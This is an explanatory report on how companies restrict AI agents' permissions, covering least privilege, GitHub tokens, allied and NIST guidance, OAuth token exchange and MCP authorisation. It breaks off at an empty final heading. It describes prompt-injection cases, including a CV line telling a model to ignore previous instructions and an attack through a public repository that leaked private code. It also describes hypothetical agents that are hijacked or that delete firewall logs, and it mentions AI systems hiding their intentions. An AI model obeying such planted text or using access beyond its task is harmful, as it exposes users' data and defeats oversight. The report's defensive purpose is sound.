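# How companies limit what AI agents may do, and how far practice differs between large and typical firms

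## What it means to give an AI agent permissions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code, search internal files and place orders. To do this work, an agent needs access to the company's systems, which already have rules about who may do what. Engineers wrote those rules for employees and ordinary programs. Giving an agent permissions therefore usually means giving it an account of its own or a key to someone else's. If the agent makes a mistake or an outsider steers it, the amount of damage depends largely on what that account or key allows and for how long.

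An AI agent's tools are functions that a program offers to the model, such as searching the mailbox, opening a file, running a command or issuing a refund. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and fills in its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool and passes the result back, and the model produces its next step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model keeps calling tools until the task is complete.

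### From a request to an action

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise one project's open issues (bug reports and requests for changes) on GitHub, a site where many companies keep their code. GitHub stores each project's code and issues in a repository. Agents can use GitHub's functions through its MCP server, a program that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server's documentation (GitHub, 2026) describes each tool: `list_issues` returns a repository's issues, `issue_read` fetches one of them, `issue_write` creates or changes one, and `create_pull_request` proposes a change to the code. The model receives these descriptions, selects `list_issues` and fills in the repository's name.

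The server turns this choice into a request to GitHub and attaches a credential, which is a secret or token that proves to a system who is asking and what they may do. GitHub looks up the credential, checks whether its scope covers this action on this repository, and either returns the issues or refuses. Scope means the set of actions and resources that a credential allows. (GitHub also has a narrower use for the word: in GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, scopes are named groups of permissions that an app can request.)

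The developer's sentence does not affect that last check. GitHub receives a request to read, write or delete something, along with a token, and uses the token to decide whether to allow the request. If the model selects the wrong tool or misreads the repository's name, the request still carries the same token, and GitHub still allows whatever that token permits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can get its authority. A user can delegate their own, or the company can issue an agent identity, which is an account used only by the agent. In both cases, whoever issues the authority fixes it at that point, and the model cannot see it while planning.

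An agent's token limits what it can do through GitHub's MCP server, even when the server shows it tools it may not use. With an older "classic" token, the server checks the token's scopes at startup and hides the tools the token cannot use, which reduces clutter and prevents pointless errors. With a newer "fine-grained" token, the server shows every tool. The agent can then try any of them, and only GitHub's API stops it, by refusing requests the token does not cover (GitHub, 2026).

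The server also has a read-only mode, which switches off every tool that writes. This limit is useful but weaker, because it works only if the agent has no other way to reach GitHub. GitHub's documentation suggests storing the token in an environment variable or a settings file on the user's machine. A coding agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to read the token, contact GitHub directly, and do anything the token permits.

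### Least privilege

Computer scientists had a rule for this long before there were agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on protecting stored information from unauthorised use or modification, included eight design principles. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (original text reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*).

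Saltzer and Schroeder gave three practical reasons for the rule. It limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also keeps interactions among privileged programs to a minimum, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely. And if someone suspects misuse, there are fewer programs to audit.

Two of the other principles matter nearly as much for agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in the rules then tends to block legitimate access, which somebody notices and reports. If the system instead lists what is forbidden, a mistake lets through access that should have been refused, and this may stay hidden in normal use. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, even when a request resembles an earlier one.

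The 1975 wording of least privilege has no explicit time limit, but later statements of the rule add one. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends that any extra right an agent receives for one action end as soon as the action does. In its current form, least privilege means that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The opposite is standing permission, which stays in force between tasks until someone removes it.

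### Why agents strain the rule

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does one thing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app. Its developer knows what the app is for and selects permissions from a fixed list, and an analyst can read the code to check that the app needs them. An agent has no such fixed program. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service like GitHub, that the work is done. The agent needs only access to that page and permission to write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The company can't know the right permissions until the user types the task, but it has normally issued the agent's credential weeks before. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's plan can change halfway as new facts come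 in, so access rules written by hand in advance soon stop matching what the agent needs to do.

A company can issue an agent a credential broad enough for every task it might get, which is too broad for nearly all of them. Or it can issue a narrow one and have the agent ask a person for each extension, but people usually say yes. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. That number alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. Still, someone who approves that many prompts is probably not studying each one.

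Excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them, because it acts quickly. Employees also often have permissions they do not need, but they mostly never use them. An agent can call one tool after another without a pause. A disclosure "can happen in seconds", as Parkinson and colleagues put it, and revoking the credential afterwards does not recover the data.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the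 model may comply. SQL injection is an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent it because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't do this because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

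Developers also cannot simply train agents to ignore everything they read. An agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on another issue, and a good summary will cover both. Tool descriptions are also outside text, and they have to change the agent's behaviour because the agent has no other way to learn what a tool does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how much it changes the task, and they find that current agents are poorly equipped to identify the source.

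### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code, which kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. So the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler let each user name a file for debugging output, and one day a user typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

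The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it acted on the user's behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which job. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access misuses in this way.

An AI agent closely resembles Tymshare's compiler. It holds the developer's credential and reads a stranger's text, and a request to GitHub looks the same whether the developer or the stranger prompted it. One important difference is that the compiler could be repaired, and Hardy describes both a patch and a better design. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises anyone who connects one to tools to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that do not themselves rely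 on a language model. David C also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Few companies would be comfortable with this rule, because an agent that reads bug reports from the public could not open private code in the same session.

### One token and about forty tools

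A single credential can give a program broad access, as GitHub's personal access tokens show. A personal access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of its user's password, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* advises users to treat it like a password. The token lets the program do what the token's owner can do, within the scopes the owner selected when creating it. To work with repositories through a classic token, developers commonly select the "repo" scope. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, this scope grants full access to public and private repositories, including the ability to read and change code, manage collaborators, and set up webhooks (automatic messages to other systems). It also covers projects and team memberships that belong to the user's organisation.

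Parkinson and colleagues worked out what this means for the assistant with the list of issues. With a classic token and the "repo" scope, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository that the user can reach. The task needs two tools that only read, in one repository. For a developer with 50 repositories, the figure in their worked example, that comes to something like 2,000 combinations of tool and repository where two would do. (The arithmetic is rough, since not every tool acts on a repository, and users can switch groups of tools on or off.)

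The developer is only partly to blame for the excess permissions. The classic scopes have no read-only option for source code, and the MCP server's documentation lists "repo" as the required scope for both reading and writing an issue. It also advises users to grant only the minimum scopes, and gives "repo" as its first example.

In a demonstration by researchers, an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent could reach the private data because it was working with the user's account. The attack did not depend on a bug in the MCP server, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*.

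In October 2022, GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to chosen repositories and to read-only access (GitHub, 2022). Every such token can also read GitHub's public repositories. If the developer had given the agent a read-only token for the one repository, the hidden instruction might still have misled the model, but GitHub would have refused its requests to read private code from other repositories or to publish anything. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such a token would have prevented the attack. They reason from the token's rules and did not run a test, but the rules are simple, and the conclusion seems safe provided that the agent had no access to a second credential.

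If the developer next wants the agent to fix a failing build, it needs permission to write code, and the job after that may involve another repository. GitHub also lists several things that fine-grained tokens cannot yet do, including contributing to a public repository where the user is not a member and accessing several organisations at once. A developer in a hurry therefore has reasons to create one classic token and leave it in place.

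### Three practices, and how far companies follow them

Security specialists recommend three main ways to limit what an agent can do. Narrow credentials give the agent only the access its task needs and, in the stricter form, expire automatically after minutes or hours. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. An audit trail is a protected record of what the agent did, with which credential, and on whose behalf.

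All of these take work, because someone has to decide what each agent needs, issue the credentials, maintain the sandbox and read the records. Security maturity is the usual term for how far an organisation's security controls are defined, enforced and checked, as opposed to improvised. For example, one company that uses GitHub may only tell its developers in a handbook to prefer fine-grained tokens, so a careless developer could still use a classic one. Another may enforce the same policy by using GitHub's settings to block classic tokens from its repositories and require an administrator's approval for each fine-grained one, and may review the list of approved tokens every few months.

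Large firms can pay for security staff, but they are not necessarily more mature, and a software company of forty people may handle tokens better than a retailer with thousands. Comparisons also depend on how each source defines a large firm. UK official statistics use a threshold of 250 employees, while industry surveys often start at 1,000, so a company with 600 employees would count as large in the UK statistics but not in those surveys.

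## What official and industry guidance asks for

Written guidance gives specialists' view of good practice, which readers need to make sense of surveys and incident reports, but it doesn't show how many companies follow that advice. The most detailed official standard for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), dates the document to 1 May 2026 and calls it the first from these five countries specifically about agents.

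### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want the company to keep a registry of approved agents and periodically compare it with the agents that are actually running. The company should refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry, including an agent that someone set up for a trial and never registered.

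The agencies say each identity should have only the privileges its task requires, limited to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". Their examples of excessive privileges are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They attribute these errors to the design stage, when organisations often grant permissions too broadly and overlook the problem.

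In an appendix on prerequisites, the agencies recommend that companies replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and withdraw any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. They warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys when a company never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them. For example, an agent that pays invoices could not pay anything until a particular invoice came up.

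A central service should also check every request against the company's policy while the agent runs, not only when it starts. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a customer-support agent broad access at startup and adds an outside supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing it. An attacker takes over that component. The agent still relies on its earlier authorisations, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already covers this case, since it requires a check on every access.

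Agents should run in isolated environments where they cannot write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete log records. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to files across the whole system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

An agent should get human approval before actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

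The agencies' strictest recommendation, in the introduction, is that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk. Later pages nevertheless contain rules for high-stakes actions, which should have a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. Those rules would have little use if every organisation kept to low-risk work, so the agencies probably expect that some will not. They also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

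### The procurement agent

The guidance includes an invented case that involves most of these controls. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action carries a trusted agent's identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy, the same pattern as Hardy's compiler.

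The agencies do not match a control to each step, but their recommendations contain at least one for every stage.

| Step in the scenario | Control in the guidance | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The company grants broad access to finance, email and contracts | Minimum privileges; separate agents for separate functions | The agent that writes to vendors could not approve payments |
| It reviews permissions only at deployment | Regular audits; a policy check on every request | Staff could find and remove access that the agent does not need |
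| Other agents trust the agent's outputs | Strict controls on what one agent hands to another | A false approval would face a second check |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool | An approved list of tools and versions, verified regularly | The company might catch the tampering, but could miss a new compromise of an approved tool |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Just-in-time credentials; human approval | A person would see the payment before it went out |
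| The logs look legitimate | Alerts for unusual behaviour; independent monitoring | An odd payment could raise an alarm despite its valid identity |

Least privilege would have helped less in this case than the agencies' emphasis on it might suggest, because an agent that approves purchases needs permission to approve them. Narrower access would have protected the contracts and the mailbox, but to protect the money the company needs the approval step or a limit on amounts and payees. Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped the attacker, who was acting through that identity, but it would have helped investigators identify which agent to examine.

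The case illustrates the agencies' view that each control will sometimes fail and that the next should limit the damage. Because the case is fictional, it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen or how well the controls work.

### Questions that NIST left open

Three months before the joint guidance, the US standards agency, NIST, asked the public how to do several of the same things. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

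One of NIST's questions is how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The joint guidance tells companies to limit privileges to the minimum required for the task but gives no method for finding that minimum. It also tells them to adjust privileges for each sub-task, which assumes that a person or system can work out what the sub-task needs. For a general office assistant, a company would have to answer NIST's question before it could follow either instruction.

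Booth and colleagues also asked how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. The agencies advise keeping agents away from the log files, which is part of an answer because it stops an agent from changing the record of what it did. Intent is harder to verify, because a log can show that an agent deleted a file and include the text the model produced beforehand, but that text may not correctly explain the deletion. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions.

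Some information becomes sensitive only when combined. Suppose an employee may see a list of projects, staff calendars and travel bookings. An agent that reads them all together might reveal a planned merger, although no single file does. Booth and colleagues asked how to judge the sensitivity of such a combined answer and whether the user may see it. Ordinary permissions do not settle this, because the system grants them file by file. The researchers also asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how an agent can prove that it acts on a particular person's behalf.

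The ten-page draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. That count indicates strong interest, but not how the respondents run their own agents. Industry groups had been raising similar points. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) had already listed delegated authority and access control at scale among the unresolved problems. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online login, responded to a separate NIST request about agent security. It described the infrastructure for managing access as "still maturing in its use and deployment", while users and agents already expect fine-grained results from it. Two trade coalitions also asked NIST for durable logs that separate what a human intended from what the agent did, as Kotz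 reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

NIST first published a reaction to the comments in August 2026, in *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the people who wrote the concept paper. The post describes five habits as unsafe. People share their own passwords and keys with agents. They give agents long-lived keys, often stored unprotected in settings files and logs. They grant access that is too broad, run agents on their own machines under their own accounts, and rely too heavily on asking a human to approve things. The post calls the first habit a "common pattern". That observation deserves some weight because the writers had read hundreds of comments and spoken to many companies, but they give no counts, and people who write to a standards agency are not a random sample of businesses.

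On 15 September NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes their recommendations to government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post in the series on agents, appeared on 27 October. The demonstration was still only planned when Galluzzo's talk was announced, so companies have principles from NIST and some detailed advice on tokens but are still waiting for the worked example.

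The project is part of the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. The initiative covers how agents prove who they are, obtain permission and work with one another across company systems. In *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a post for the software vendor WorkOS, Paktiti divides it into three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. Crowell & Moring noted in May that the initiative's guidance and standards were still under development.

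### Where the documents agree and differ

There is hardly any dispute about the basic controls. The six agencies and NIST both want an agent to have its own identity, narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and a record that links its actions to a responsible person. *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, an industry document the Coalition for Secure AI published in March 2026, also treats agents as distinct identities. NIST adds that the essential tools already exist in established standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. Standards for agents are unfinished, but a company can't reasonably use that as an excuse for giving an agent a permanent, all-purpose key.

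The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a list of threats that a company can consult when working out what could go wrong with its own agent. OWASP is a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. In their joint guidance, the agencies list the Top 10 as a further resource and recommend OWASP's work for this kind of planning. They also caution that OWASP's older list for language models concentrates on weaknesses of the models, so a company using it alone might miss dangers specific to agents. Crowell & Moring see a legal use for the agentic list, because a company that works through it before launch has a record of the risks it considered.

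The clearest disagreement is over human approval. The agencies recommend "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps", along with live monitoring and the ability to interrupt a task. NIST warns that frequent requests produce consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit this by sending repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve". Similarly, users of an agent that keeps asking for permission learn to click "allow" without reading. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly every request and may have formed that habit.

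The agencies' later section on operation removes much of the conflict. There they reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and tell companies to sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. NIST mentions pre-approved "flight plans", under which a user accepts a course of action once instead of confirming every step. A company could follow both by asking for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. The drawback is that the safety of all other actions then depends on the agent's permissions being set correctly.

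The agencies and NIST also differ on how far companies should go with agents. The agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive work and put containment ahead of efficiency. The title of NIST's paper refers to accelerating adoption, and its possible demonstrations include agents that analyse security data and agents that help deploy software. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the security agents carry elevated risk. A company that took the agencies' rule literally could not use agents to analyse security data, and might hesitate to use them to help deploy software.

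Each document is aimed at only some kinds of company. The joint guidance addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry, and distinguishes developers, vendors and operators of agents within those groups. NIST's project concentrates on enterprises, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

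### Which duties are binding

The joint guidance creates no legal duty. When the NSA (2026) announced it, the agency "encouraged" organisations to review it and adopt its measures. The document carries a disclaimer that its contents are general material and no substitute for professional advice. NIST's concept paper is even further from a rule because it is a draft made up largely of questions.

Some governments bind their own departments. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added statements on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. Some begin "Agencies must", and these require an agency to assign a human who is accountable for decisions that result from an agent, maintain human oversight, and explain how the system reaches its decisions. The wording on records is weaker. Accountability "may include" documented records that others can audit, and the rules for auditing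 an agent's memory use "should". None of these statements applies to a private company that uses an agent for its own business.

In the United States, private firms may first face such duties through government contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a clause, still a proposal in May 2026, for companies that sell AI capabilities through the General Services Administration, the federal government's main purchasing agency. It would require them to keep relevant logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. Because the clause would cover only the logs a contractor already has, a contractor that recorded little would have little to keep. The Department of Defense has also signalled mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys, which Congress wants based on existing reference documents as far as possible. Crowell & Moring thinks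 the joint guidance may well influence those requirements. If it does, recommendations that are voluntary today would become contract terms, at first for firms that sell to the government.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including transparency, technical safeguards and human oversight. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants can qualify, whereas one that tidies up a code repository normally would not, however independently it works. Crowell & Moring write that high-risk systems include "high-autonomy agents", but autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, with the duties taking effect in stages. China's policy on agents, published on 8 May 2026, a week after the joint guidance, sets out safety principles and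 also promotes rapid adoption.

Older, more general laws still apply. A European company must protect its customers' personal data whether an employee or an agent opens the file, and a court or regulator could find that the company breached that duty by giving an agent too much power. But such laws typically require "appropriate" security and leave the company to decide what that means. For most private firms, then, agent identities and expiring credentials are good practice but not specifically required by law.

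### Can a firm without security staff follow this?

The four main sections of the joint guidance, on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, contain 108 recommended practices. A company with a security department can divide these among specialists, but a company of forty people may have one person looking after all its computers, so it is fair to object that the agencies wrote the guidance for larger companies.

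The work is somewhat less than the number suggests. The agencies label 48 of the practices, in the sections on design and development, as mainly for businesses that build agents. Operators need these only as a reference when choosing a product. The practices also repeat a good deal, with least privilege and logging each appearing in several places. That still leaves 60 practices on deployment and operation, which the agencies address to both vendors and firms that only use agents. Some are well beyond a small firm, such as running several independent monitoring systems that check one another, having specialists attack the agent as an exercise, and obtaining cryptographic proof that the agent is running unmodified code.

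Other practices need little expertise. A small firm can restrict an agent to low-risk work, give it a read-only credential for one folder or repository, set an expiry date and require the owner's approval for payments. These steps would have prevented much of the damage in the procurement case. However, the agencies do not rank their recommendations or identify a minimum set. A reader without a security background cannot easily tell that limiting the agent's access should come well before a trust score for its behaviour, because both appear in the same list.

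Neither the joint guidance nor NIST's concept paper has a section for small firms, though the joint guidance lists a Canadian Cyber Centre primer on the top ten AI security actions among its further resources. A short checklist for small companies would help, but it could not add features that a product lacks. If an agent's supplier offers only one permanent key with full access, the customer cannot make that key expire after an hour.

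Small firms therefore depend heavily on what vendors build and which settings they turn on by default. NIST makes a similar point about consumers, who will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure option is also the easy one. A representative of Atsign, which sells identity technology for agents, commented under NIST's post that unsafe set-ups exist because they were the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance will not fix this. The argument serves Atsign's commercial interest but is plausible, particularly for firms where nobody is responsible for fixing the set-up later.

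## How narrow and short-lived credentials work

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds. When a support employee opens a case, the agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the order in the shop's database and asks a payments service to return the money. Official guidance recommends giving this agent narrow access that expires, but the shop still has to choose how the agent logs in. That choice determines what a thief could do with a stolen credential and whether the log shows who was responsible.

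### Four ways to log in

| Login | What a thief gains | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own session | Everything the employee may do, until the session ends | The employee, even when the agent acted |
| Shared API key | Everything the key allows, often for months | The key, but no particular agent or person |
| Agent identity | The agent's own rights, until its credential expires | The agent, but not who asked |
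| Delegated access | The rights the employee passed on, until the token expires | The agent and the employee |

The employee's session is the easiest to set up, because the agent uses a login that the employee's computer already holds. The payments service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. An issuer can restrict an impersonating token to certain actions or a short time, but an ordinary session carries all of the employee's rights, including many unrelated to refunds.

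An API key is a fixed string that the shop pastes into the agent's settings, and several programs often share one. Anyone who holds the key can use it, it does not identify its user, and companies find it hard to replace. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". Kasselman and colleagues work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other technology firms. Their paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. According to the draft's status page, an IETF working group has since adopted it, and a successor replaced it in September 2026.

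If the refund agent has its own identity, the shop can see that the agent made a payment and can shut off that agent alone. But if fifty employees use the agent, the log does not show which of them asked for the payment. The agent might also issue a refund at the request of a trainee who isn't allowed to approve one, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

Delegated access deals with both problems, as long as the payments service checks the employee's rights as well as the agent's. It suits work that a person requests. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight is not acting on a person's request, so it needs its own identity.

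In practice the log may be less clear than the table suggests. Jones and colleagues let the issuer decide whether a token identifies both parties. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a single-author draft, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. A shop with two software suppliers might therefore have to look for the agent's name in a different place in each supplier's records.

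### Issuing a token for one refund

OAuth is a widely used standard that gives a program limited access to an account without giving it the owner's password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, and the tool or service that receives the token accepts or rejects it. The process for a refund could go as follows.

The agent's software first has to prove what it is. If it used a stored password for this, the shop would still have a long-lived secret to protect. SPIFFE, a set of specifications for giving programs an identity, avoids the password by having other systems confirm what the software is. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, a program that does this in two stages. First, a helper program on each machine proves which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document from AWS, and the SPIRE server checks the document with AWS.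 When the refund software then requests an identity, the helper gets details about it from the operating system, including which user account it runs under and where its file is stored. The software receives an identity only if these details match an entry that the shop's staff registered earlier.

The identity comes as a certificate or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because someone who intercepts a token can present it as their own. SPIRE also works with Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but someone has to run its server, install the helper on every machine and maintain the register. A small company would probably rely on a provider instead.

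Next, the refund software asks the authorisation server for access to the payments service. The employee has already logged in and approved the agent's access in a browser, so the software can present a token for the employee along with one for itself. It also states the service and scope it needs. Jones and colleagues call this token exchange, because the software exchanges the tokens it has for a new one with a particular purpose.

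The authorisation server checks its policy. It may confirm that this agent can act for this employee and that the employee can issue refunds. If so, it signs a token with roughly these contents:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The support employee | The person on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `act` (actor) | The refund agent | The party that is acting |
| `aud` (audience) | The payments service | The only service that should accept the token |
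| `scope` | `refunds:create` | The action it allows |
| `exp` (expiry) | Ten minutes after issue | When it stops working |

The payments service checks the signature and each field, then applies any rules of its own. It refuses the token after ten minutes, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. The standard does not set a lifetime, so the shop has to choose one. Jones and colleagues give examples of tokens that last a minute and an hour.

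A token can easily be broader than its owner intended. If the software asks for two scopes at two services in one request, it is asking for both scopes at both services, even if it needs only one scope at each. Using a separate token for each service avoids this. Exchanging a token also leaves the original valid. If the agent trades a broad employee token for a narrow refund token but keeps both in the same file, anyone who steals the file can still use the broad one.

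Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The surrounding software attaches the token after the model has chosen an action, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot get it to print the token in a reply.

### What a short life is worth

A 90-day key lasts 12,960 times as long as the 10-minute refund token. A thief who copies each at a random moment in its life can use the key for an average of 45 days and the token for an average of five minutes. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, from the foundation that hosts the SPIFFE project, gives the same reason for short-lived keys, that they are useless to an attacker once they expire.

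The benefit is clearest when nobody notices a leak right away. Suppose a log file containing both credentials becomes public and the shop notices a day later. Outsiders could have used the key throughout that day, and it still works until somebody revokes it. The token expired within ten minutes of being issued, quite possibly before anyone found the file.

However, this does not make the token 12,960 times safer, because a thief with an automated script needs only seconds to empty an account. Also, an agent that works around the clock would need a new token every ten minutes, so there would always be a valid one to steal. If the shop instead handles 20 separate cases a day and issues a ten-minute token only for each case, a valid token exists for 18,000 minutes in 90 days, or about 14% of the time. The shop gets this reduction only if it ties tokens to tasks instead of renewing them automatically.

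How long a thief can keep access also depends on the longest-lived secret in the chain. According to the vendor Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*, SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default and its identity tokens five minutes. Someone who stole the refund agent's certificate and its private key could request new refund tokens for up to an hour and use the last one for another ten minutes, about 70 minutes in all. If the agent instead identified itself with a fixed password, the thief could keep requesting tokens until someone changed the password, so the ten-minute expiry would achieve very little.

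OAuth has a related weak point in refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without the user logging in again. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to keep replacing refresh tokens for programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as an app on a user's computer.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to agents. The current rules date from 28 July 2026. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) illustrates them with the example of a user asking a desktop assistant to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store.

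The assistant first contacts the file store without a token. The store refuses the request and points to a document that lists the authorisation servers it trusts. The user logs in to one of these servers and approves the access. In its token request, the assistant must specify that the token is for this file store, and the store must check this each time the assistant presents the token. If a malicious MCP server received a token and tried to use it at another company's server, the second server should reject it.

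The file store may need data from a separate storage service. It must get its own token for that service and may not forward the assistant's. Forwarding would let every service in the chain misuse or leak the assistant's token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has firmer rules on where a token works than on how much it allows. Servers that support MCP authorisation must check that each token was issued for them. Issuing short-lived tokens and requesting only the necessary scopes are recommended but not required, and authorisation as a whole is optional. Tools that run on the user's own computer and exchange data directly with the agent's software should not follow this procedure at all. They take their credentials from the computer's environment, where many developers keep a broad GitHub token, so an agent can comply fully with MCP and still hold a permanent key.

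MCP supports the half of just-in-time access that grants a right only when the agent needs it. If the refund agent can read orders and then tries to issue a refund, the server should reject the request and specify the missing scope. The agent's software can then request a new token, which the user may have to approve. This process is called step-up authorisation in the rules.

The new token should include the earlier scopes as well as the added one, so that the agent keeps the access it still needs. The agent's access therefore tends to grow during a session. If a server does not specify the required scopes, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a careless supplier might include every scope.

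Dissanayaka notes that each step-up creates a separate event that can be audited. But the procedure still depends on a person reading the request before approving it. Kasselman and colleagues also warn that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not authorisation. The approval should go through the authorisation server, for instance as a notification on the employee's phone. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

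### What Microsoft and Okta provide

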